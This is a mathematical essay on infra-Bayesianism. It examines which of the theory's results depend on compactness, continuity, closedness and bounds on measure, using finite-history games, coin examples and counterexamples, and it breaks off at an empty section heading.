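# Which Infra-Bayesian Results Need Topological Assumptions

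## What infra-Bayesianism claims and the mathematics it is stated in

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn and choose well when none of its hypotheses describes the world completely. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, presented it in a sequence of online posts in 2020. An infra-Bayesian agent holds a set of probability distributions, rather than the single distribution a Bayesian agent holds, and rates each course of action by its lowest expected payoff under any distribution in the set.

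The sets of probability distributions and the worst-case rule are both older than infra-Bayesianism. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) trace the sets to Isaac Levi, who called them credal sets, and to Peter Walley, who built a general theory of imprecise probability around them. They add that natural axioms on preferences imply the worst-case rule. Kosoy and Appel contributed a way of updating such sets and a link to reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting. Their posts are hard to read. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor now warns that the notation is obsolete and recommends Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* to newcomers.

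### When the truth is missing from the hypotheses

A Bayesian agent begins with a prior, which gives each of its hypotheses a probability, and shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted its observations best. If the prior gives the true environment any positive probability, the setting is "realizable" and strong guarantees hold. One is the merging-of-opinions theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, which Gelb cites in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*. If the agent keeps to one policy, its predictions converge to the true probabilities of its future observations, though it may stay wrong about what would have happened under another policy. If the prior gives the true environment probability zero, the theorem does not apply, and the agent's predictions may never become accurate.

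Gelb's illustration is an agent that watches a coin and assumes it has a fixed bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand. Its forecasts follow Laplace's rule of succession: after n tosses with k heads, the chance of heads on the next toss is (k + 1)/(n + 2). A coin that strictly alternates lies outside the agent's hypotheses, but the forecast still settles at 1/2, which is the best that a fixed bias can do. If the faces instead come in runs that double in length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on), the forecasts never settle. After the run of four heads, the agent has seen five heads in seven tosses and gives heads a chance of 6/9, just as eight tails begin. At the end of every run, it gives a chance of about 2/3 to the face that just came up, and that face then doesn't appear again for longer than the whole sequence so far.

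A larger class of hypotheses would fix this particular failure. Diffractor argues that no class will fix them all, because a real agent's environment is the whole world, which contains the agent itself and perhaps others more complex than it, and an algorithm cannot use an exact description that takes more computation than the algorithm can perform. Kosoy and Pathak describe the same problem in a known game between two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy lies in some class H. The strategy that does well against everything in H may itself fall outside H, and then at least one player faces an opponent whose strategy is not in H.

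One reader of Gelb's post objected that a learner can learn a hypothesis without being able to simulate it. For example, the size of a graph's largest clique (points that all connect to one another) and the size of its largest independent set (points of which no two connect) are both intractable to compute in general. But a learner that can choose its queries can tell the two functions apart with just one, the complete graph on n points, whose largest clique has n points and whose largest independent set has one. The person who replied in the same thread agreed but called such cases contrived. They found it implausible that a class of hypotheses that people can actually write down, and that an agent can feasibly learn, would include an exact description of the universe. That seems right, but it means that the case for the truth being missing from the class rests on a judgement of plausibility,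 because the mismatch in computing power alone does not prove it.

Learning theorists usually respond with an agnostic guarantee, which assumes nothing about the environment and requires only that the learner do about as well as the best strategy in a given class. Kosoy and Pathak point out that this carries over badly from forecasting to acting. Agnostic reinforcement learning usually needs an unmanageable amount of data, and good bounds exist only for very simple cases.

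The infra-Bayesian remedy is to let a hypothesis describe the world only in part. In Diffractor's example, the agent can say only that "every other bit is a 0" in a stream of bits. The corresponding hypothesis is the set of all distributions over bit streams with this property, which leaves the remaining bits unconstrained. Kosoy and Pathak describe a game in which an adversary may pick any environment consistent with the true hypothesis, and the learner must compete with someone who knows that hypothesis but not the adversary's choices. Diffractor calls the adversary Murphy. If nobody is working against the agent, it still does at least as well as the guarantee. This approach still requires some form of realizability, since one of the partial descriptions has to be true. The guarantee is useful only if that description rules something out.

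A betting example from Gelb's post shows how a Bayesian and an infra-Bayesian can behave differently. Two independent yes-or-no questions each have an even chance of "yes". Omega, a very good predictor of both the answers and its opponents, picks one question to ask. The opponent may decline or bet on an answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong. Bob, a Bayesian who takes Omega's choice to be unrelated to his own bets, accepts because the bet looks favourable. But he is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega asks one he gets wrong, so he loses 47.5 cents a round on average. Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian, considers every joint distribution of answers and questions in which the four pairs of answers are equally likely. For any bets she might plan, one of these distributions has Omega ask a question she would get wrong whenever there is one. Betting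 therefore has a negative expected value in the worst case, while declining always gives zero, so she declines. The example is finite, and the calculation uses no limits or topology.

### The objects of the theory

In one example game, the agent calls heads or tails each round, then sees a coin land, and gets a reward of 1 for a right call and 0 for a wrong one.

A *history* is an infinite alternating sequence of actions and observations, here calls and faces. A *finite history* is a prefix that many infinite histories share, such as the calls and faces of the first two rounds. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action after every finite history, such as "always call tails" or "call tails first, and afterwards call whatever came up last". Policies are deterministic throughout. An agent can randomise by consulting a random-number generator, whose output then counts as an observation. Diffractor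 favours this arrangement because a generator in the world may be biased, insecure or absent.

An *environment* is a rule that gives the probability of each observation after every history and action. A coin with a 1/4 chance of heads in every round is an environment, and so is a coin that lands heads with chance 1/4 after a tail and never after a head. A policy and an environment together fix the probability of every finite history. If the actions in a history are those the policy takes, the history's probability is the product of the environment's probabilities for its observations. If the agent always calls tails with the first coin, the chance of seeing a tail and then a head is 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16.

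A *payoff function* f represents the agent's preferences by assigning every history a number between 0 and 1. Usually, f is the sum of the rewards, with the reward in round t multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 and rounds count from 0. The sum is then multiplied by 1 − γ so that it cannot exceed 1.

Now suppose the agent knows only that the chance of heads is at most 1/4. For a single toss, its belief is the set of all distributions that give heads a chance of at most 1/4. This is a *credal set*, a closed convex set of probability distributions. Closed means that the set contains its limits. The set of chances strictly below 1/4 is not closed, because 0.24, 0.249, 0.2499 and so on approach 1/4, which is not in the set. Convex means that the set contains every mixture of its members. The set of chances that are at most 1/4 or at least 3/4 is not convex, because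 an even mixture of 1/4 and 3/4 is 1/2.

The *worst-case expectation* h(f) is the infimum, or greatest lower bound, of the expected payoff over the set. A bet that pays 1 on tails has h = 3/4, and a bet that pays 1 on heads has h = 0. Together the two bets always pay exactly 1. Their separate values would add up to 1 under a single distribution, but here they add up to only 3/4 because a different distribution in the set is the worst one for each bet.

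This kind of ignorance is distinct from ordinary uncertainty, and an agent can have both. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a small working agent for problems with finitely many outcomes. The agent averages over hypotheses that have prior weights and takes the minimum over hypotheses that have none. For example, suppose a rival hypothesis about the coin above puts the chance of heads at 3/4 or more. A bet on heads has a worst-case value of 0 under the original hypothesis and 3/4 under the rival. The agent values the bet at 3/8 if each hypothesis has a prior weight of 1/2, and at 0 if neither has a weight.

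Sets of probability distributions are not enough once an agent has to update on observations. Suppose that with probability 1/2 the organiser cancels the toss and pays the agent 1, and that otherwise the coin falls as before. On learning that the toss will go ahead, a Bayesian ignores the cancelled branch. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps track of its value with an *a-measure*, a pair (m, b) of a non-negative measure m, which is like a probability distribution except that its total need not be 1, and a constant b of at least 0. The value of a payoff f under this pair is m(f) + b, where m(f) is the expectation of f under m. Here m is the coin's distribution multiplied by 1/2, and b is 1/2, the contribution of the cancelled branch. The constant never changes which action is best when there is only one distribution, but different members of a set can have different constants, which affect which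 member is the worst case. An *infradistribution* is a set of a-measures in a standard form defined by seven conditions, normalised so that the payoff 0 has worst-case expectation 0 and the payoff 1 has worst-case expectation 1. It is *crisp* if it comes from a credal set alone, with no constant terms.

A *causal law* is a hypothesis given by a set of environments. It assigns to each policy the set of distributions over histories that the policy could produce in those environments. In the repeated game, one causal law is given by all environments in which the chance of heads never exceeds 1/4, whatever the history. The coin's bias may then change from round to round and even depend on the agent's calls. Under this law, "always call tails" has a worst-case discounted payoff of 3/4, and "always call heads" has a worst-case discounted payoff of 0. The most general kind of hypothesis, a *belief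 function*, assigns a set of a-measures to each policy, and this assignment need not come from a set of environments. A belief function can therefore describe worlds that depend on the policy itself, such as one with a predictor who knows what the agent would do in situations that never arise.

### Compactness, continuity and convergence

The founding posts state all this in the language of topology, the general study of limits. For histories, the terms have fairly concrete meanings. The distance between two histories is γ^t, where t is the round in which they first differ. With γ = 1/2, histories that differ in the opening round (t = 0) are at distance 1, and those that first differ in round 10 are at distance 1/1024. A sequence of histories converges to a given history when its members agree with that history for more and more rounds.

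A space is *compact* if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a point of the space. The set of numbers strictly between 0 and 1 is not compact, because the sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on converges to 0, which is outside the set. The space of histories is compact whenever the agent has finitely many actions and observations. In any infinite sequence of histories, infinitely many must then share the same first round, infinitely many of those must share the same second round, and so on. Choosing one history from each stage, each later in the sequence than the last, gives a subsequence that converges to the history made up of the shared rounds. If infinitely many observations are possible, the space is not compact, because histories that open with observation 1, observation 2, observation 3 and so on are all at distance 1 from one another, so no subsequence of them converges.

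A payoff function is *continuous* if histories that are close enough have payoffs as close as one likes. When there are finitely many possible actions and observations, this means that for any tolerance there is a round T after which nothing that happens can change the payoff by more than the tolerance. A discounted sum of rewards is continuous, since everything from round T onwards contributes at most γ^T. A payoff of 1 if heads *ever* comes up, and 0 otherwise, is not continuous. Histories in which the only head falls in round 10, round 100, round 1000 and so on all have payoff 1, but they converge to the history without heads, which has payoff 0.

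A continuous function on a compact space attains a maximum and a minimum. For the maximum, some sequence of points has values approaching the least upper bound. A subsequence of these points converges, and by continuity the value at its limit equals that bound. Gelb's *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* uses this to show that each individual environment has an optimal policy. Policies form a compact space in which two policies are close if they agree on all short histories. Expected payoff varies continuously with the policy, which can be shown by cutting off the payoff at a distant round.

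The theory also needs a notion of convergence for probability distributions, and it uses *weak-\** convergence, in which a sequence of distributions converges to μ if the expected value of every continuous payoff converges to its expected value under μ. The founding posts call the corresponding topology the weak topology, as do Kosoy and Pathak, who require credal sets to be closed in it. With finitely many actions and observations, weak-\* convergence to μ means that the probability of each finite history converges to its probability under μ. This holds because the payoff "1 if the history begins this way, 0 otherwise" is continuous, and every continuous payoff can be approximated as closely as one likes by a payoff that depends only on the early rounds.

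Appel preferred weak-* convergence to total variation because two worlds that differ only very late ought to count as close. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Suppose a coin always lands tails in one world, while in another it lands tails for a thousand rounds and heads ever after. The event "heads comes up at some point" has probability 0 in the first world and 1 in the second, so their total variation distance is 1, the maximum, and it would still be 1 if the change came after a million rounds. In the weak-* sense, however, the worlds with later and later changes converge to the world of endless tails. An agent with γ = 0.99 has little reason to care about the difference between the two original worlds, because for a given policy their expected discounted payoffs differ by at most 0.99^1000, about 4 parts in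 100,000.

Appel linked this preference to the true environment being missing from the hypotheses. Total variation requires a perfect match among the hypotheses, whereas weak-* convergence requires only hypotheses that stay accurate for longer and longer. The set of all distributions over histories is also compact in the weak-* topology. It is not compact in total variation, because the worlds that switch to heads after one round, two rounds, three rounds and so on all stay at distance 1 from one another. For a single toss, or any finite set of outcomes, the two notions of convergence agree.

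### The claims, and three grades of assumption

Five claims carry most of the theory's weight, and the founding posts prove each of them in the setting just described.

1. Sets and functionals match. An infradistribution determines its worst-case expectation h, a function from payoffs to numbers, and every h with the right properties comes from exactly one infradistribution.
2. Updating on an observation is well defined and dynamically consistent, which means that the plan the agent would have chosen beforehand is still the one it prefers afterwards.
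3. Optimal policies exist: some policy attains the greatest worst-case expected utility.
4. Problems with predictors, such as Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box or leaves it empty according to what it expects the agent to do, can take the form of a set of ordinary environments.
5. Learnable classes are learned. If some way of acting does nearly as well in the long run as knowing the true hypothesis would, for every hypothesis in a countable class, then so does a policy that is optimal for a prior giving each of them positive weight.

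The matching of sets and functionals, the update rule and the treatment of predictors are designed to meet three requirements that Diffractor set at the outset. Sets that behave identically had to count as one hypothesis, each hypothesis had to have a sensible update, and the framework had to handle worlds whose behavior depends on the agent's policy.

The proofs assume compact spaces, continuous payoffs, closed and convex sets, and much else. A proof can use an assumption that the claim does not need, so the way to test an assumption is to drop it and check whether the claim still holds.

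An assumption is *essential* if the claim is false without it, which a counterexample can show. For example, when distributions converge in the weak-* sense, the expected values of a continuous payoff also converge. This can fail if the payoff is discontinuous. In a sequence of worlds that switch from tails to heads later and later, a payoff of 1 if heads ever comes up and 0 otherwise has expected value 1 in every world. Its expected value is 0 in the limiting world, where heads never comes up.

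An *attainment* assumption is needed only to ensure that an exact maximum or minimum exists. Without it, the claim still holds up to an arbitrarily small error. If the agent knows that the chance of heads is strictly below 1/4, a bet on tails has worst-case expectation 3/4. No coin in the set yields exactly 3/4, but some come arbitrarily close. Kosoy and Pathak define the value of an action as a minimum over its credal set, and the value of a hypothesis as a maximum over actions. In the linear problems they study, actions and outcomes fill balls in Euclidean space, which are closed and bounded, and both the minimum and the maximum exist. Elsewhere, an infimum and a supremum could replace them.

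A *bookkeeping* assumption, such as convexity, fixes a standard form for hypotheses and changes no expected value. For example, replacing the set of all coins with a chance of heads between 0 and 1/4 by just its two extreme coins leaves h(f) unchanged for every payoff f, because the expected payoff is linear in the chance of heads and so is lowest at one end.

An assumption's grade depends on the claim it is graded against. Convexity, for example, does not affect the value of any bet. But it is essential to the claim that different sets always differ in some value, because the set of just the two extreme coins and the set of the full range from one to the other have identical worst-case expectations.

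## What becomes trivial with finitely many histories, and what does not

Suppose that the heads-or-tails game stops after T rounds, and nothing else in the setting of the founding posts changes. The agent has two actions and the coin has two faces, so there are 4^T histories. An assumption that serves only to control infinitely long histories is unnecessary here, so any assumption that still matters must serve another purpose.

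A policy gives an action after every finite history. In the three-round game, the agent must act after 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 possible histories, so there are 2^21 = 2,097,152 policies. Many of these differ only at histories they never reach. For example, an agent whose first call is heads never sees a history that opens with a call of tails, so its plans for those histories have no effect. Since a deterministic agent's past calls follow from its policy, only the faces it has seen can vary. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, the fifth part of Gelb's sequence, accordingly defines a policy for a game of fixed length as a map from strings of past observations to actions. Three rounds have 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 such strings, and therefore 2^7 = 128 policies. For T rounds there are 2^(2^T − 1) policies, which is 32,768 for four rounds, more than two billion for five, and a 308-digit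 number for ten.

### What finiteness settles

In the three-round game, a probability distribution over histories is a list of 64 non-negative numbers that sum to 1, and an expected payoff is a weighted sum of 64 payoffs. Weak-\* convergence becomes ordinary convergence of the 64 numbers. Convergence in total variation is equivalent, because the total variation distance between two distributions is at most 32 times the largest difference in the probability of any one history. This factor is half the number of histories, so it grows with T. With infinite histories no finite factor works, so the two notions of convergence differ.

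With finitely many histories, every payoff function is continuous. Two different histories of three rounds must differ by the last round, so they are at least γ² apart, and no history has others arbitrarily close to it. The payoff of 1 if heads ever comes up is discontinuous on infinite histories because the only head can come arbitrarily late. With three rounds it can't, so the payoff is continuous. Gelb's fifth part still specifies a continuous loss function when it defines expected loss on a finite set, although every loss function on a finite set is continuous.

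The set of all distributions is compact. Any sequence of distributions has a subsequence along which the first of the 64 probabilities converges, which in turn has a subsequence along which the second converges, and so on. After 64 steps all the probabilities converge, and their limits are non-negative and sum to 1, so they form a distribution.

A best policy exists because each of the 128 policies has a worst-case expected payoff, and any finite list of numbers has a largest. The argument doesn't require the hypothesis to give similar beliefs for similar policies, or any single distribution to attain the worst case. It also covers worlds that react to the policy itself.

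With an infinite horizon there are uncountably many policies, and even for a single known environment the proof has to cut off the sum of losses at a distant round. *Proof Section to an Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* splits the gap between the expected losses of a policy π and a nearby policy into three errors, each less than a third of the tolerance. Two come from cutting off the sum, one under each policy, and the third comes from the difference between the two policies before the cut-off. In a game of fixed length, the cut-off can be the end of the game, so the first two errors are zero. A sequence of policies from a finite set that converges to π eventually equals π, and from then on the third error is zero too.

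Existence alone is a weak result, though, when a ten-round game has a 308-digit number of candidate policies. For decision processes whose transitions are credal sets, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* gives an algorithm that computes an optimal policy over a finite horizon. It also shows that, over an infinite horizon with discounting, there is an optimal policy whose choices do not depend on the time.

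### The seven conditions on an infradistribution

The founding posts define an infradistribution in a slightly larger space than the space of a-measures. An *sa-measure* is a pair (m, b) in which m may give some histories negative mass, as long as b is at least the absolute value of the total negative mass. For a single toss, m could be −0.3 on heads and 0.2 on tails, with b = 0.3. The value of a payoff f under this pair is 0.3 − 0.3 f(heads) + 0.2 f(tails), which is never negative because payoffs are at most 1.

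The sa-measures are exactly the pairs that never give a payoff function a negative value. A pair (m, b) gives its lowest value to the payoff function that is 1 wherever m is negative and 0 elsewhere, and that value is b minus the total negative mass. With finitely many histories, this is a valid payoff function, so the equivalence is immediate. With infinitely many, it can be discontinuous, so the original proof approximates it by continuous functions.

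Adding an sa-measure to a pair produces a pair that values every payoff at least as highly. A set can therefore include all the pairs produced this way without changing its worst-case expectations. The founding posts call the enlarged set the *upper completion*. For example, suppose a set contains only the pair (m, 0), where m is the coin that always lands heads. This set values f at f(heads). The pair (0, 1) values every f at 1, which is never lower, so it belongs in the upper completion. The difference between the two pairs has mass −1 on heads and b = 1. This is an sa-measure but not an a-measure, so adding only a-measures would leave out (0, 1).

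A *minimal point* of a set is a pair that is not the sum of another pair in the set and a nonzero sa-measure. Every pair in a closed set is the sum of a minimal point and an sa-measure, possibly zero, so the minimal points alone determine all the worst-case expectations. The founding proof of this uses Zorn's lemma, a form of the axiom of choice. Appel thought the lemma might be avoidable, and the following argument avoids it, even for infinite histories. For any pair in the set, the founding posts show that the members of the set that give that pair when an sa-measure is added form a compact set. One of these members therefore has the lowest value of m(1) + 2b, where m(1) is the total mass of m. That member must be minimal, because m(1) + 2b is positive for every nonzero sa-measure.

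An infradistribution is a set of sa-measures that meets seven conditions.

1. The set is nonempty, since an infimum over no pairs is not a number.
2. It is closed. Sets that are not closed can lack minimal points. With a single possible outcome, for example, the pairs (λ, 0) with λ above 1 have none.
3. It is convex, which puts sets that differ only by mixtures into one standard form.
4. It is upper complete, meaning that it equals its own upper completion. Together with the first three conditions, this leaves exactly one set for each pattern of worst-case expectations.
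5. Its minimal points are a-measures, with no negative mass. This ensures that raising a payoff never lowers its value.
6. Its minimal points are bounded: some number caps the total mass λ of every one of them. A weaker version requires only that h be uniformly continuous, which means that for any tolerance there is a δ such that two payoff functions within δ of each other on every history have values within the tolerance.
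7. It is normalised, so that h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1.

Having finitely many histories does not guarantee that a set is closed, convex and upper complete. But any nonempty set can be given these properties without changing its value for any continuous payoff, so they don't matter when the only question is what a bet is worth.

The condition on minimal points is more substantial. It has nothing to do with limits, and it too can fail with just two outcomes. One example is the closed, convex, upper complete set generated by the pair with mass 2 on tails and b = 0, and the pair with mass −1/2 on heads, mass 1 on tails and b = 1/2. This set is normalised: the payoff 0 has values 0 and 1/2 under the two pairs, and the payoff 1 has values 2 and 1. But a bet that pays 1 on tails and nothing on heads has values 2 and 3/2, so under this set the bet is worth 3/2, more than a certain payoff of 1. Requiring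 the minimal points to be a-measures rules out such sets.

Normalisation does not involve limits either. In the earlier example of the toss that the organiser may cancel, the pair was half the coin's distribution with b = 1/2, so h(0) = 1/2 and h(1) = 1. Subtracting 1/2 from b and doubling both parts gives back the coin's distribution with b = 0. In general, normalisation subtracts h(0) from b and divides both parts by h(1) − h(0), which works whenever h(0) and h(1) differ. If they are equal, the set has a single minimal point of the form (0, b), so the agent's payoffs do not affect its worst case. Normalisation then fails, just as a Bayesian cannot condition on an event of probability zero.

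### An open set of coins

Even with finitely many histories, a set of distributions over them can fail to be closed, because there are infinitely many such distributions.

Consider a single toss and the set of all coins whose chance of heads, p, lies strictly between 0 and 1. As with the coins strictly below 1/4, a bet's expected value can have an infimum that no coin attains, such as 0 for a bet on heads. For any payoff f, the expected value is p·f(heads) + (1 − p)·f(tails), and its infimum is the smaller of f(heads) and f(tails). Adding the endpoint coins, p = 0 and p = 1, closes the set without changing any infimum, so closedness here only ensures that the infimum is attained.

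An agent that holds the open set is sure that heads is possible, unlike one that holds the closed set. For a payoff of 1 if heads ever comes up, this difference changes the worst-case value only if the tosses never end. With T tosses of the same coin, the chance of at least one head is 1 − (1 − p)^T, which falls to 0 as p does for any fixed T. With a thousand tosses and p at one in a million, it is about one in a thousand. The payoff is therefore worth 0 in the worst case under either set. If the tosses never end, every coin with p above 0 lands heads at some point with probability 1, so the payoff is worth 1 under the open set and 0 under the closed one.

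Replacing a set with its closure does not change the value of any continuous payoff, but it can change the value of a discontinuous one. In the finite model every payoff is continuous, so a set and its closure give every bet the same value. With infinitely many histories, taking the closure is harmless only if the theory also restricts the payoffs.

### An unbounded set on a single outcome

Over finitely many histories, every credal set is bounded, because all its members have λ = 1 and b = 0. A closed credal set is therefore compact, so every payoff has a worst distribution in it. Boundedness needs to be checked only when λ and b can vary.

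It can fail with just one possible outcome. A payoff is then a single number f between 0 and 1, the measure m is a single number λ, and the value of f under an a-measure is λf + b, a straight line in f. The family here consists of all pairs (λ, b) with λ at least 1/2 and b = 1/(4λ). The table gives the values of four payoffs under four of these pairs, and the infimum over the whole family.

| λ | b | f = 0 | f = 0.01 | f = 0.25 | f = 1 |
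|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.625 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 5.05 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.505 | 12.505 | 50.005 |
| all pairs | | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The infimum of λf + 1/(4λ) over λ > 0 is √f, because the expression exceeds √f by (√(λf) − 1/(2√λ))², which is zero when λ = 1/(2√f). Each payoff f > 0 therefore has its own worst pair, and smaller payoffs have worst pairs with larger λ. At f = 0 the values are 1/(4λ), which approach 0 as λ grows but never reach it.

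The upper completion of this family meets every condition except the cap on λ. It is closed, but no pair attains the infimum h(0) = 0. Adding the missing endpoints to the open interval of coins gives it a minimum, but the √f example can't be repaired this way because the missing pair would need an infinite λ.

In the finite model, a minimum can fail to be attained in this way only if the payoff is 0 on some history. If the payoff is at least c > 0 on every history, then any a-measure with a value below K has λ below K/c and b below K. The a-measures that could be the worst case therefore lie in a closed and bounded region, so one of them attains the minimum. Within an infradistribution, losing the minimum again affects only attainment and leaves the values unchanged.

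A prior over infinitely many well-behaved hypotheses can produce the same shape. Again on a single outcome, let hypothesis number i (i = 1, 2, 3, …) have the two pairs (4^i, 0) and (0, 1), so its value at f is the smaller of 4^i·f and 1. Give it prior weight 2^−i. The mixture is unbounded even though each hypothesis is bounded. At f = 4^−k the mixture's value is 3·2^−k − 2·4^−k, which is close to 3√f when k is large. The founding posts give a sufficient condition for a mixture to stay bounded, which is that the sum of each hypothesis's weight times its cap on λ is finite. Here the terms are 2^i, so the sum diverges.

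Gelb's fifth part works with objects that rule this out. A *contribution* on a finite set is a list of non-negative numbers whose total is at most 1, and one can read the missing probability as the probability of a logical contradiction. A hypothesis is a closed, convex set of contributions that contains the all-zero list and, for each contribution in it, every contribution below that one. When losses are translated into utilities, a contribution with total λ becomes an a-measure with b = 1 − λ, so a contradiction counts as the best possible payoff. Since λ is at most 1, boundedness holds by definition. Closedness is still required, because without it the worst-case loss might be a supremum that no contribution attains.

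Appel called the cap on λ convenient rather than essential. With the cap, one can skip taking the closure after an update, and many proofs in the founding posts use it to get a compact set. The revised definition that Kosoy and Appel adopted later includes a cap, so it excludes the √f example.

### Where the two kinds of trouble meet

The square root function has infinite slope at 0, so a small increase in payoff from 0 can raise the value by arbitrarily many times as much. It is still uniformly continuous, so the √f set satisfies the weaker version of the boundedness condition. With finitely many histories, every set that meets the other conditions also satisfies this weaker version.

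To see why, take two payoffs f and f′ that are within δ of each other on every history, and let p be the smallest nonzero payoff that f gives. Then f′ is at least (1 − δ/p)·f on every history. This is immediate where f is 0, and elsewhere f is at least p, so f′ is at least f − δ, which is at least (1 − δ/p)·f. Raising a payoff never lowers its value, h is concave (a mixture of two payoffs is worth at least the same mixture of their values), and h(0) = 0, so h(f′) is at least (1 − δ/p)·h(f). The value therefore cannot suddenly drop. It cannot suddenly jump upwards either, because a pair that gives f nearly its worst-case value gives f′ almost the same value. So h is continuous, and it is uniformly continuous because the lists of payoffs between 0 and 1 form a compact set.

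The proof depends on p, the smallest nonzero payoff, which may not exist when there are infinitely many histories. Fix the agent's calls, and let x_n be the infinite history in which only the n-th toss is heads. Consider the set generated by the pair (0, 1) and, for every n, the pair with mass n on x_n and b = 0. The value h(f) that this set gives a payoff f is the infimum of 1 and all the numbers n·f(x_n). Let f pay 1/n if the first head comes on toss n, and 0 if heads never comes. This payoff is continuous, and its value is 1. Now change f so that it pays 0 whenever the first head comes after toss k. No history's payoff changes by more than 1/(k + 1), but the value falls from 1 to 0 however large k is, so h is not continuous. If the game stops after T tosses, the same construction gives an h whose value changes by at most T times the largest change in payoff, so h is continuous but gets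 steeper as T grows.

This example needs both infinite histories and unbounded mass. If λ never exceeds some number L, changing every payoff by at most δ changes the value by at most Lδ, so a cap on λ alone would have prevented the jump. A cap also restores the missing minima for continuous payoffs, even with infinite histories. One can choose minimal points whose values approach the infimum. Their λ and b stay bounded, so by weak-\* compactness a subsequence converges to a pair in the closed set, and that pair attains the infimum.

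The restriction to continuous payoffs, the choice of weak-\* convergence over total variation, and the compactness argument for optimal policies matter only when there are infinitely many histories. The cap on λ matters when a set of a-measures is unbounded, which can happen even with a single outcome. Crisp hypotheses never need the cap. Uniform continuity of h is a separate requirement only when there are infinitely many histories and λ has no cap.

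## When a set of beliefs and its worst-case expectations carry the same information

An agent that ranks policies by worst-case expected payoff uses its set of a-measures only to compute the worst-case expectation h(f) of each payoff function f. Once it has these values, it could discard the set without losing information. The founding posts prove a duality theorem by which the set can be rebuilt from the values.

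Let X be a compact metric space, such as the space of histories when the agent has finitely many actions and observations, and let payoff functions be continuous with values between 0 and 1. The worst-case expectation h of any infradistribution over X is concave, monotone (raising a payoff never lowers its value), uniformly continuous and normalised. Conversely, every h with these four properties is the worst-case expectation of exactly one infradistribution, which consists of all sa-measures (m, b) such that m(f) + b is at least h(f) for every payoff function f.

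Other properties of the set also correspond to properties of h. The earlier bound on h for capped λ has a converse. If h never changes by more than L times the largest change in payoff, then λ is at most L at every minimal point. For a crisp infradistribution, h(c + af) = c + a·h(f) whenever a is non-negative and the payoffs stay in range. For a single probability distribution, h is linear. Appel pairs the concavity of h with the convexity of the set, but h would be concave even if the set were not convex, because an infimum of linear functions is always concave.

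Appel did not claim that all of this was new, and thought the more elementary theorems had probably appeared in work on convex analysis. For crisp infradistributions, the correspondence between sets and functionals is the same as in Walley's theory of imprecise probability and Shige Peng's work on nonlinear expectations.

### Lines above a graph

With a single possible outcome, a payoff is one number f between 0 and 1, and a pair (λ, b) is the straight line λf + b. Take h(f) = √f, the example from the unbounded set above. The matching set consists of all the lines that never pass below this curve. To recover the curve from the lines, one has to show that every point above the curve lies above at least one line. For example, the line with λ = 1 and b = 0.25 touches the curve at f = 0.25, where both have height 0.5, so it rules out a value of 0.6 there. At f = 0 the curve is vertical and no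 line touches it, but the set contains steeper and steeper lines whose heights at f = 0 get arbitrarily close to 0.

Such lines exist because concavity makes the region on or under the graph of h convex, continuity makes it closed, and a straight line can separate a closed convex region from any point outside it. Without continuity, the duality can fail even with one outcome. For example, let h(0) = 0 and h(f) = 1 for every f above 0. This h is concave, monotone and normalised, but any line that stays above it has b of at least 1, so the lowest value these lines give at payoff 0 is 1, not 0.

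With two outcomes, the lines become planes. For a coin whose chance of heads is at most 1/4, h(f) is the smaller of f(tails) and 1/4·f(heads) + 3/4·f(tails). The graph of h has two flat pieces that meet in a ridge where f(heads) = f(tails). Each coin in the credal set defines a plane that touches the graph along the whole ridge. Away from the ridge, only one coin's plane touches the graph, and that coin's chance of heads is either 0 or 1/4.

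When there are infinitely many histories, the space of payoff functions is infinite-dimensional, and the Hahn–Banach theorem gives the separating hyperplane. Its slope is a continuous linear functional, a linear rule that assigns a number to every payoff function. The set of beliefs has to consist of measures, though, so the functional must be an expectation under a measure. By the Riesz representation theorem, every continuous linear functional on the continuous functions on a compact space is the expectation under some finite signed measure, which may have negative mass. The measure is countably additive, so the mass of the union of a sequence of disjoint events is the sum of their masses. The founding posts rely on this identification of functionals with measures without proving it, and it is the step that fails on the natural numbers.

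We can then use monotonicity to remove the negative mass. Suppose the hyperplane of (m, b) lies above the graph and m has total negative mass N. Deleting the negative part of m and lowering b by N gives a new pair. Its value for a payoff f is the old pair's value for the payoff f′ that equals 1 wherever m is negative and f elsewhere. The old pair's value for f′ is at least h(f′), and h(f′) ≥ h(f) by monotonicity, so the new hyperplane also lies above the graph. If f′ is discontinuous, the earlier approximation by continuous payoffs works here too.

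The proof that different sets have different worst-case expectations also uses separation, but in the space of pairs. Let A and B be sets in the standard form, and let M be a pair in B that is not in A. Some continuous linear function φ is lower at M than at any member of A. φ cannot be negative on any sa-measure, because adding large multiples of that sa-measure to a member of A gives other members of A, so φ would have no lower bound on A. Any such function is a positive multiple of m(f) + b for some payoff f. The value of f at a history x is φ of a unit mass at x, divided by φ of the pair (0, 1). A and B therefore give f different worst-case expectations.

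For f to be continuous, the unit masses at histories that converge to x must converge to the unit mass at x. They do in the weak-\* sense, but not in total variation. Uniqueness would fail if sets only had to be closed in total variation. Fix the agent's calls, and let x_n again be the history in which only the n-th toss is heads. The set of all probability distributions on these histories is convex and closed in total variation, but it doesn't contain the unit mass at the history without heads. Adding that unit mass and its mixtures with the distributions already in the set doesn't change the worst case of any continuous payoff, because the payoff at the history without heads is the limit of the payoffs at x_n. So two different sets would have the same h.

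### What minimal points add

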